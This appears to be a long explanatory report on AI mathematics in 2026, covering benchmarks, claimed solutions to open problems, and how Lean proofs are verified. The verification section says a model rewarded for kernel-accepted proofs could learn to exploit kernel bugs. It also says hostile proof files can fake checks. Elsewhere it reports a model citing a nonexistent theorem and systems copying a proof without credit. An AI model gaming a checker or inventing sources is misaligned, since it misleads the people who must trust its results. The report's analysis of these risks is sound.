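The PutnamBench problems date back as far as 1962 and have published prose solutions. Tsoukalas and colleagues held back their Lean proofs to keep models from training on them, but a model may still have learned the argument from the prose. A new competition avoids this because its problems don't have published solutions yet. AxiomProver had solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the 2025 Putnam on 6 December, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. It solved the other four over the following days, when people could already have posted solutions, so eight is the safer figure. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens.

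### The olympiad

The olympiad's problems are new each year as well, but the conditions for AI systems have changed. In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which took up to three days on a single problem, while the students had nine hours for all six. In 2025, OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in prose, so it needed no translation, and it kept to the students' time limits. The score rose by only seven points, from four solved problems to five, but the 2025 conditions were much closer to the students' own.

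A company can run many copies of a model at once, so the time limit doesn't cap computation. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose the cost per problem. OpenAI arranged its own grading, but Google DeepMind reached the same score in 2025 and the olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs, so OpenAI's claim isn't the only evidence for that year's level. The full marks for 2026 are the companies' own claims, and if they are right, future olympiads can show only that systems have become cheaper or faster.

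### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked expert mathematicians to write original problems for its FrontierMath benchmark and kept nearly all of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

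Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lets a model reason at length and run Python programs, with a limit of 1 million tokens per problem, including what the model reads. Once the model has used 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message. The answer is a short Python function that must return the result within 30 seconds. A correct result scores one point, and a wrong or missing one scores zero.

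OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The Decoder reports that the funding became public only after OpenAI announced a record score. On the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. OpenAI could therefore have trained a model on many of the problems used to test it.

The results don't suggest that OpenAI's access to some of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems raised its models' scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't. Figures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* imply that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved 3 of the 28 and 5 of the 20 over two runs. Training on the visible problems should have produced the opposite pattern, although these results could hide a small advantage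 if the held-out problems happen to be easier.

Errors in the problems were a bigger difficulty. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that the grader for one Tier 4 problem was faulty. Regrading the old answers showed that five GPT models or settings had solved the problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A wider, AI-assisted review followed in the spring. On 12 June Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. The new set has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

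Three months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent (40 out of 41) on the new Tier 4, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). The tier has 43 problems, but two are public and don't count. The model then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best systems. In fourteen months, the best score had risen from about 5 per cent.

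Some of that rise may come from the corrections, because a model can't score on a problem whose official answer is wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 old problems in January. Epoch AI later corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.2 Pro had also been right on all 12 corrected problems, and none of its original 15 had been removed, it would have scored 27 out of 41, or 66 per cent. The corrections therefore account for at most about half of the rise since January, and probably much less.

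Access to the answers is also a poor explanation for Astra's score. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it missed at most one of the problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI has to send its questions to OpenAI's servers to test OpenAI's models, but it doesn't have to send the solutions.

### First Proof

FrontierMath problems must have a definite answer that a program can check, which rules out most of what mathematicians prove. First Proof instead consists of lemmas to prove. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas from their own unpublished work and gave everyone a week to prove them. They released their own proofs, each at most five pages, on 14 February.

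The organisers had already tried the best public models, which produced confidently worded proofs of all ten problems. Only the proofs of problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed. A sketch of a proof for problem 1 had also been online, but the models couldn't fill in its gaps. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later reported that amateurs and mathematicians who built networks of public models had solved one more problem.

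OpenAI and Google did better with systems that the public couldn't use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, first said that six of its proofs had a high chance of being correct, but within a week the company had withdrawn the one for problem 2. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI stands by its proofs of problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the experts consulted judged that Google's Aletheia had solved problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, though they disagreed about problem 8. Between them, the two companies may have solved eight problems, but neither solved problem 1 or 3.

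The two efforts differed in how much people helped. OpenAI's staff suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of a few attempts at some problems. The model was still in training, and it solved problem 4 two days after problem 6. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, Pachocki conceded that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". Google said that nobody intervened in Aletheia's work.

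The organisers had planned no formal grading, and they found some of the submissions almost impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. They changed the rules for the next round, which *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. They ran every system themselves, with one attempt at each problem, no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Thirty specialists then marked the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning ones the referee would trust another expert to make without checking the result.

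| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Marking | Informal discussion | Blind, by about 30 experts | Blind, by about 30 experts |
| Best system | 6, one disputed | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| OpenAI's public model, one prompt per problem | – | 5, for $117 | 7, for $36 |
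| Solved by at least one system | About 8 | 7 | 10 |

The best system in June and October was ProofCouncil, an academic harness that calls several companies' models many times. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best June result at "six or seven". First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each got two more correct answers in October than in June.

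The rise from June to October is encouraging for the developers, but it is an imprecise measure of progress. Each round had only ten problems, and the problems differed between rounds. The October round also gave negative marks for wrong answers, so a system scored higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong answer. The June problems weren't a random sample of research lemmas, because the organisers had tested the candidates on several public models and dropped one that a model could immediately reduce to a known result. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten.

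The June referees' comments describe strengths and faults in the proofs that the total scores don't show. One system solved a problem about a randomly disturbed equation with a new approach that impressed all three referees. No system made substantial progress on one geometry problem. In its attempt, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, but the paper it cited contains no such theorem. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who also wrote the problem. None of them properly credited him, and one reused his labels and followed parts of his paper line by line. Referees still passed these proofs because they were asked mainly to judge correctness.

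By October the systems cited the literature better, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Seven solutions from ProofCouncil, which used Astra as its main model, had adequate citations. Every solution from a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, contained major errors.

### How far the standard objections apply

The most common objection to benchmark scores is contamination, where a model has seen the problems or their solutions in training. This makes the older results on miniF2F and PutnamBench less convincing, because the material has long been public. The objection largely doesn't apply to new competition problems or First Proof's unpublished lemmas. But a new problem may still resemble an old one, as the Möbius band problem did, and Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems tended to do best on such problems. High scores on new lemmas are therefore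 good evidence that a system can adapt known arguments, but weaker evidence that it can invent new ones.

Selective reporting is harder to rule out when developers run their own tests. In January 2026 someone in the Lean community's chat asked the developers of a prover tested on Putnam problems when they had chosen its settings. The proofs were the system's own work if the developers had fixed the settings before running it, but closer to a collaboration if they had adjusted them after studying its failures. Since June, First Proof has addressed selective reporting by running each system once and publishing the failures. Companies can still decline to take part, and its rules exclude models that the public can't use, so it doesn't measure the strongest unreleased systems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on randomly chosen conjectures, most of them unsolved.

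None of these benchmarks fully controls for compute. FrontierMath limits tokens, and ProofBench, a newer Lean test, allows 40 turns per problem, according to Epoch AI. First Proof limits time but not spending. In October, ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, or about $210 each, while Astra solved seven with a single prompt for about $5 each. ProofCouncil's two extra problems therefore cost more than $900 each. But Astra's single prompt also solved two more problems than its predecessor had in June, for less than a third of the price, so higher spending can't explain the whole improvement.

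Self-grading matters most for proofs in prose. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their system Ansatz on First Proof's June problems and reported ten passes out of ten. A language model had accepted full proofs for nine, and the researchers counted a partial answer to the tenth as a pass. The nine include the geometry problem on which every system had failed in June. Ansatz may have solved it, since some of its searches ran for longer. But the researchers distinguish their model's verdicts from expert validation, and further reviews of claims the model had accepted produced disagreements. Until specialists have read the proofs, the ten passes aren't comparable with the seven problems for which human referees accepted solutions.

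## Which open problems have AI systems solved, how often and at what cost?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found solutions already in print. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

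Erdős left more than a thousand problems. One is whether 4/n is a sum of three unit fractions for every n from 2 up, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. By February 2026 AI tools had helped to solve about 100 of them, at first by finding existing solutions in the literature, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). A count of "solved" problems can therefore include some that people had solved long before. In at least two cases, however, ChatGPT had constructed a valid proof of its own.

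Later results were more clearly new. The table leaves out Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

| Date (2026) | Problem | System | Human role | Published cost | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By February | About 100 Erdős problems | Mainly ChatGPT and Gemini models | Varied | None | At least two original proofs judged valid |
| May | Unit distances (disproof) | Internal OpenAI model | Staff chose a set of Erdős problems | None | Outside mathematicians checked it |
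| Mid-2026 | Cycle double cover | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | OpenAI credits the model with the whole proof | Under an hour, 64 subagents | One favourable early review |
| July | Jacobian conjecture (disproof) | Claude Fable | Levent Alpöge prompted it | None | Researchers treated it as settled by August |
| August | Ten results | Internal version of Astra | People helped prepare the papers | About $2,000 in all | Lean proof for each |
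| By early October | Five problems, in six papers | Meta's Muse Spark | Mathematicians were co-authors | None | Not reported |
| 6 October | 372 families of results | Internal OpenAI model | Usually a single prompt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Lean for 127 at release |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis (disproof) and two others | Internal OpenAI model | Not disclosed | None | Hypothesis in Lean; outside groups reviewing |
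| 24 November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture (disproof), sunflowers, linear programming | Internal OpenAI model | Not disclosed | None | Lean proof for Hirsch; no peer review by 30 November |
| December | Covering three-dimensional bodies | Gemini 4 Carbon | Minimal, by report | None | A second system wrote a Lean proof |

### Points at distance 1

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair uses two points.

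The same grid gives more pairs at other distances. Since 3² + 4² = 5², a point well inside a large grid has 12 others at distance 5. Four are in its own row or column, and eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those 12 points at distance 1, which gives about 6n pairs. Erdős chose distances that occur in more and more ways as the grid grows. His construction has n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

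On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even for 10¹⁰⁰ points, n^0.014 is only about 25, so the gain is tiny at ordinary sizes. But the exponent for Erdős's grids falls towards 1 as n grows, and the new exponent does not, so the new arrangements eventually have more pairs. The best upper bound is still proportional to n^(4/3), so the growth rate remains unknown.

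Grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Two grid points can be a distance 5 apart in many ways because 5 factors among these numbers as (2 + i)(2 − i). The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, and so more differences of length 1. Number theorists already knew the tools for showing that such systems exist, but it was a surprise that these tools applied to points in a plane.

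Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose model it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems, but it didn't say how many problems were in the collection. A week later, human researchers used the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

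### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns whether one can undo polynomial formulas. For example, the formulas u = x + y² and v = y turn a pair of numbers (x, y) into another pair (u, v). They are easy to undo, because y = v and x = u − v².

The Jacobian determinant measures how much such formulas stretch area near each point. For two variables it is

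(∂u/∂x)(∂v/∂y) − (∂u/∂y)(∂v/∂x).

In the example, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. Whenever polynomials can undo the formulas, the determinant is a non-zero constant. Keller conjectured that, for complex numbers and any number of variables, polynomials can also undo the formulas whenever the determinant is a non-zero constant.

A counterexample has to send two different inputs to the same output while keeping the determinant constant. It is easy to meet the first condition alone. The formulas u = x² and v = y send (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the same output, but their determinant is 2x, which varies. In a counterexample, every term of the determinant that contains a variable has to cancel. Anyone with algebra software can check proposed polynomials by expanding the determinant and substituting the two inputs. A counterexample also works for every larger number of variables, since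 one can add variables that the formulas leave unchanged, but the conjecture may still hold for fewer.

Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, had the company's Claude Fable model find a counterexample in July. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a researcher's joke that "one guy bullying his Claude during the World Cup final" started the summer's run of results. The joke seems to refer to Alpöge, and if so, his contribution was mostly persistence.

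### Ten results for $2,000

In August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model at the time. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each, at the public price of the company's Sol model. People and the model then prepared the manuscripts together, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result.

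Ehrhart's volume conjecture is the easiest of the ten to picture. It concerns how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is a grid point and no other grid point lies inside it (grid points on the edge are allowed). On squared paper, the maximum area is 4.5 squares, which the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) achieves. OpenAI's model produced a claimed solution for every dimension.

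The $2,000 covers only the successes and leaves out the cost of developing the model. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each one.

Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported within a day that it had solved five. The two models found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's problem. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, fairly complained that OpenAI had published no control group. Alpöge's test suggests that Astra's results partly reflect OpenAI's decision to try these problems at all. But he started with problems that a model had already solved, which is a large advantage over choosing among thousands.

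The choice of model mattered for at least one of these problems, the theorem on quantum games. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016. A month before OpenAI's announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the full version, and it made little progress. If Alpöge numbered the problems in OpenAI's order, this was one of the five that Fable solved.

### The October releases

OpenAI expanded these tests because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from the model that had worked on Navier–Stokes. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes part of the usual prompt, which told the model to solve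 the problem "even if the problem is 'open'".

The release, catalogued in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which sets limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to many problems. It also includes a manuscript on how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always differ in colour. Mathematicians already knew that seven colours are enough, and Aubrey de Grey showed in 2018 that four are not. OpenAI claims that five are not enough either.

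OpenAI published three more results on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the work needed to tell whether a formula with true-or-false variables can be made true must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ combinations, though there are better methods than trying them all. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that the model found the disproof on 16 October and that a Lean version existed a day later. OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, to lead the outside review.

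### Corners, petals and linear programs

A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and one can walk along its edges from any corner to any other in at most three steps, a number called its diameter. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that a flat-sided convex shape with n faces in d dimensions has diameter at most n − d. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010, but with counterexamples that exceed the bound by only about 5 per cent. Researchers then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which states that some polynomial in n and d always bounds the diameter.

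On 24 November OpenAI published a 57-page disproof. Its shapes have 2d faces in d dimensions, as a cube does, but their diameter, the most edges a shortest path between two corners can need, can exceed any chosen power of d. Diameter matters for linear programming, the task of finding the best choice under limits such as 2x + 3y ≤ 12. The allowed choices form a flat-sided shape, and the widely used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. If even the shortest path can be enormous, no version of the method that stays on the edges can be fast in every case.

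Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, doubts that the disproof will change much in practice. An AI system told her that the smallest of OpenAI's shapes has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Real programs also shift the limits slightly as they work, and she and her colleagues had already shown that this makes a version of the method fast. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, she writes that she believes the disproof because of its Lean certificate and hasn't looked at the argument.

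A second paper from that day claims a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Mathematicians have known polynomial-time methods since 1979, but these take more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

A third paper is about sunflowers, which are groups of sets in which every pair shares the same elements. The sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} form one, with 1 at the centre and 2, 3 and 4 as petals. Erdős and Richard Rado showed that any large enough collection of w-element sets contains a sunflower with three petals. They conjectured that, for some constant C, any collection of more than C^w sets is large enough, and OpenAI claims to have proved the conjecture.

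The day before, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This 1979 conjecture implies that the permanent of a matrix (the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus) has no fast general formula. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof had passed three independent proof checkers, but no full review by mathematicians was public.

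### Results from Google and Meta

In Google's latest result, researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove a conjecture Hugo Hadwiger made in 1957, according to Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026). The conjecture is that any convex body in three dimensions can be covered by at most eight smaller copies of itself, all placed the same way round as the original. A cube needs all eight, because each smaller cube can cover only one corner.

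Mathematicians worked with Meta's Muse Spark in the normal chat window and wrote six papers that solve five open problems, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports. Neither company's result comes with a count of failed attempts.

### Success rates and cost per result

Only two efforts on open problems have a usable count of the problems attempted. The release of 6 October came from attempts on about 4,000 problems. The Erdős set in Epoch AI's FrontierMath has 68 problems, and each model had at most $300 or 72 hours for each one. The best model solved two, and all the runs together reportedly solved five for more than $220,000 in total.

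| Effort | Problems tried | Solved | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 6 October, all families | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| The same, only those with Lean proofs | About 4,000 | 127 | 3.2% | Not given separately |
| Epoch AI's Erdős set, best model | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | At most $10,200 per solution |
| The same, all runs | 68 | 5 | 7.4% | Over $44,000 per solution |
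| OpenAI, August | Not disclosed | 10 | Unknown | About $200 per solution |

The costs in the table measure different things. Epoch AI's figures include failed attempts, while OpenAI's three hours is an average over only the results it published. If each failed attempt in October also took three hours, the whole effort took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family of results. The true figure could be higher, because a model may work longest on problems it can't solve.

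Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 9.3 and 2.9 per cent. If the best model had a 9.3 per cent chance of solving each of Epoch AI's 68 problems, it would solve about six on average, and two or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time.

The choice of problems probably matters most. Epoch AI fixed its set in advance, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't compare the difficulty of the two sets. Other tests show how much this choice can matter. OpenAI stood by half of its proofs in the first round of First Proof, but the organisers had chosen lemmas they had already proved. The Lean agent h1's high success rate likewise came from five Erdős problems that two systems had already solved.

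OpenAI's October model was also unreleased and, by the company's account, stronger than GPT-6 Astra, whereas Epoch AI's figure presumably comes from a model that outsiders can use. The budgets are harder to compare, since OpenAI reported hours of ChatGPT Pro and Epoch AI set a limit in dollars. Epoch AI's total spending would have covered about eleven full passes through the set at the $300 limit, but it produced only three more solutions than the best model found in one pass.

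The rate can change by a factor of three depending on what counts as a result. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI described the 372 families as solutions to open problems or significant progress on them, so some aren't full solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with Lean code. Counting only those would bring the rate down almost to Epoch AI's. That rule is too strict, because a proof without a Lean version may well be right, though OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts that had none.

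A count can also miss results. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication contained the circuit bound, but OpenAI didn't announce it as a separate result. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it after publication. Williams said that researchers had regarded this kind of problem as a "black hole" since the early 1970s, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). Zamir thinks the bound may matter more than everything OpenAI's models had solved before.

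### How much the results matter

Some mathematicians rate the best results very highly. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a person who proved the October result on the zeta function would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The Fields Medal is the most prestigious prize for mathematicians under 40. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, called the unit-distance proof a milestone. He also described two occasions when GPT-5.6 Pro solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

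Others think machines have mostly found the problems that suit them. One example is a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced in mid-2026. The conjecture is that in any network where no single edge holds two parts together, one can choose loops that together use every edge exactly twice. On a cube, the borders of the six faces do this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that Bloom called the proof "very nice" but said somebody could have found it in the 1980s. He suspected that people tried the obvious version, saw it fail and gave up, while the model kept trying small variations. He expected more such successes but thought such problems were probably only a small proportion of the total.

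Counterexamples may also suit machines because few people spend years looking for an exception to a conjecture that nearly everyone believes, and an exception needs no general theory to be convincing. The unit-distance and Jacobian results both fit this description. But at least five of the ten August results (the bounds on sphere packings, codes and circuits, the theorem on quantum games, and Ehrhart's conjecture) make claims about every case, so no single example could have proved them. The same is true of the sunflower and Hadwiger results.

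Neglect of the problem explains some of the AI systems' successes but clearly not others. One mathematician joked, in a post that thezvi quotes, that a colleague was the only person to have seriously tried a certain problem in ten years. But Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. Polymath projects, in which many mathematicians work on one problem together online, had tackled both the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and the sunflower conjecture without settling either. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he ran both projects.

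The October release suggests that models don't succeed only on neglected problems. According to thezvi, it covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list called Proof of Atlas. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, its success rate on them was 18 per cent, about double the rate for the whole set. However, the ranking is informal, and some of the 90 may be partial results.

It is less clear what the results imply about other abilities. In every case in the table, people had already stated the question precisely. Alexei Khokhlov of the Russian Academy of Sciences points out, in Nakanune.ru's report, that AI systems haven't yet shown they can pose their own scientific problems. Many of the solutions also combine known ideas. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said the October zeta-function proof uses things people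 "had toyed with" but never put together. That is a limited kind of originality, though Keating had never expected to see the result proved in his lifetime.

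## How can anyone know that a machine-made proof is right?

The evidence for these results is largely that their Lean code compiles. That alone is weak evidence, because anyone can write a two-line Lean file that compiles and appears to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Trusting a formal proof requires checking whether the code compiles, whether its main theorem is the intended one, which axioms it uses, whether the kernel is sound, and whether the file is safe to run.

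### How a Lean file can mislead

Many claimed proofs fail at the start. Rute wrote in the Lean community's chat in December 2025 that the code from AI systems and from cranks often doesn't compile. But this file does:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

It gives a famous name to a trivial statement and then proves that statement. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because it is valid.

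People can also change a statement by accident when they translate it into Lean. If a translator left out the requirement that the outside force in the Navier–Stokes problem be smooth, the file would still compile, but the theorem would be nearly worthless, because almost any velocity that blows up would satisfy it.

Another file has the right statement but assumes what it is supposed to prove:

```lean
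import Mathlib
axiom obvious : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := obvious
```

The command `#print axioms` exposes this trick by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, even indirectly. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain only three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
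- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1 and 13 both mean one o'clock.

If the author left a gap with `sorry` anywhere in the argument, the list also contains `sorryAx`.

Kernels can have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Lean's developers fixed a serious one on 28 July 2026. A malicious program could have used it to make the kernel accept any statement, even a false one. A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but its developers had only recently fixed a different one. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

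A careful checker has to deal with safety before compiling anything, because Lean tactics are programs that can do anything on the user's computer while the file compiles. A hostile file could take over the machine and fake every later check. For high-stakes proofs, The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes down the intended theorem. The tool then compiles the proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it runs the data through the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the one written down.

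Lean's manual classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. This is sensible even if nobody intends any harm, because developers reward models for any proof the kernel accepts, and a model could therefore learn to exploit a bug in the kernel.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

In Alpöge's case, the intended theorem was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the formal statement in a journal sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof. Mathlib's definition is short:

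```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

This is the hypothesis as stated earlier, with −2, −4, −6 and so on written as −2(n + 1) and the real part of s written as `s.re`. The definition also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and Mathlib therefore has to assign one there. The American Institute of Mathematics used the same definition to state the hypothesis in a list of problems in Lean. A mathematician has to read only this statement and the definitions it relies on to know what the 17 million lines prove.

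menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* lists what the Lean and Mathlib communities had checked when they issued their joint statement on 21 November. They had confirmed that the problem was stated correctly, that the code compiled, that it proved the expected theorem, and that the proof was valid. They ran their checkers on an exported copy that contained no executable code, according to the passages that Mint (2026) quotes, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere.

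Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. The table shows their status on 22 November, according to unwire.hk and iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

| Check | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|
| Compilation | All 175,187 files compiled, and dozens of people had repeated this |
| Statement | Two comparison tools matched all five main theorems |
| Axioms | Only the three standard ones |
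| nanoda, written in Rust | Accepted the full exported proof |
| con-leche | Accepted the full exported proof |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| Lean's own kernel | Accepted the files; a recheck of the full export was still running |

The Hindustan Times points out that using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. But one still has to trust the logic behind those guarantees and the computer that runs the checker.

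Understanding AI concludes that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but a flaw in Lean's logic could also make every checker that relies on it accept a false proof. Kumar's example also shows that using several checkers offers less protection against a proof designed to exploit bugs in more than one of them. Neither possibility seems likely here. Within a week, Anthropic staff had rewritten the proof in two much shorter forms that also passed the checks, and a proof that depended on obscure bugs would probably not have passed after being rewritten.

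The joint certificate covers only the original hypothesis, but the five theorems in Sutherland's log include the generalised hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. One of these functions is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. The same question remains open for L-functions that come from elliptic curves and other objects.

### Less complete checks

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also has a Lean version, but reports describe its checking in much less detail. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported on 22 September that the Lean code had compiled. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who also worked on the AlphaEvolve tests, said that mathematicians seemed to agree on that basis that the proof was correct. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, later reported that people had not yet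 verified the Navier–Stokes proof with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

Alpöge and Buckmaster's stronger claim, that a fluid can break down with no outside force, was even less certain. Nobody outside their team had checked it when they announced it in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

A Lean version may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's November paper claims that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4, even if it uses division. The Lean files cover only methods without division, as Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* notes.

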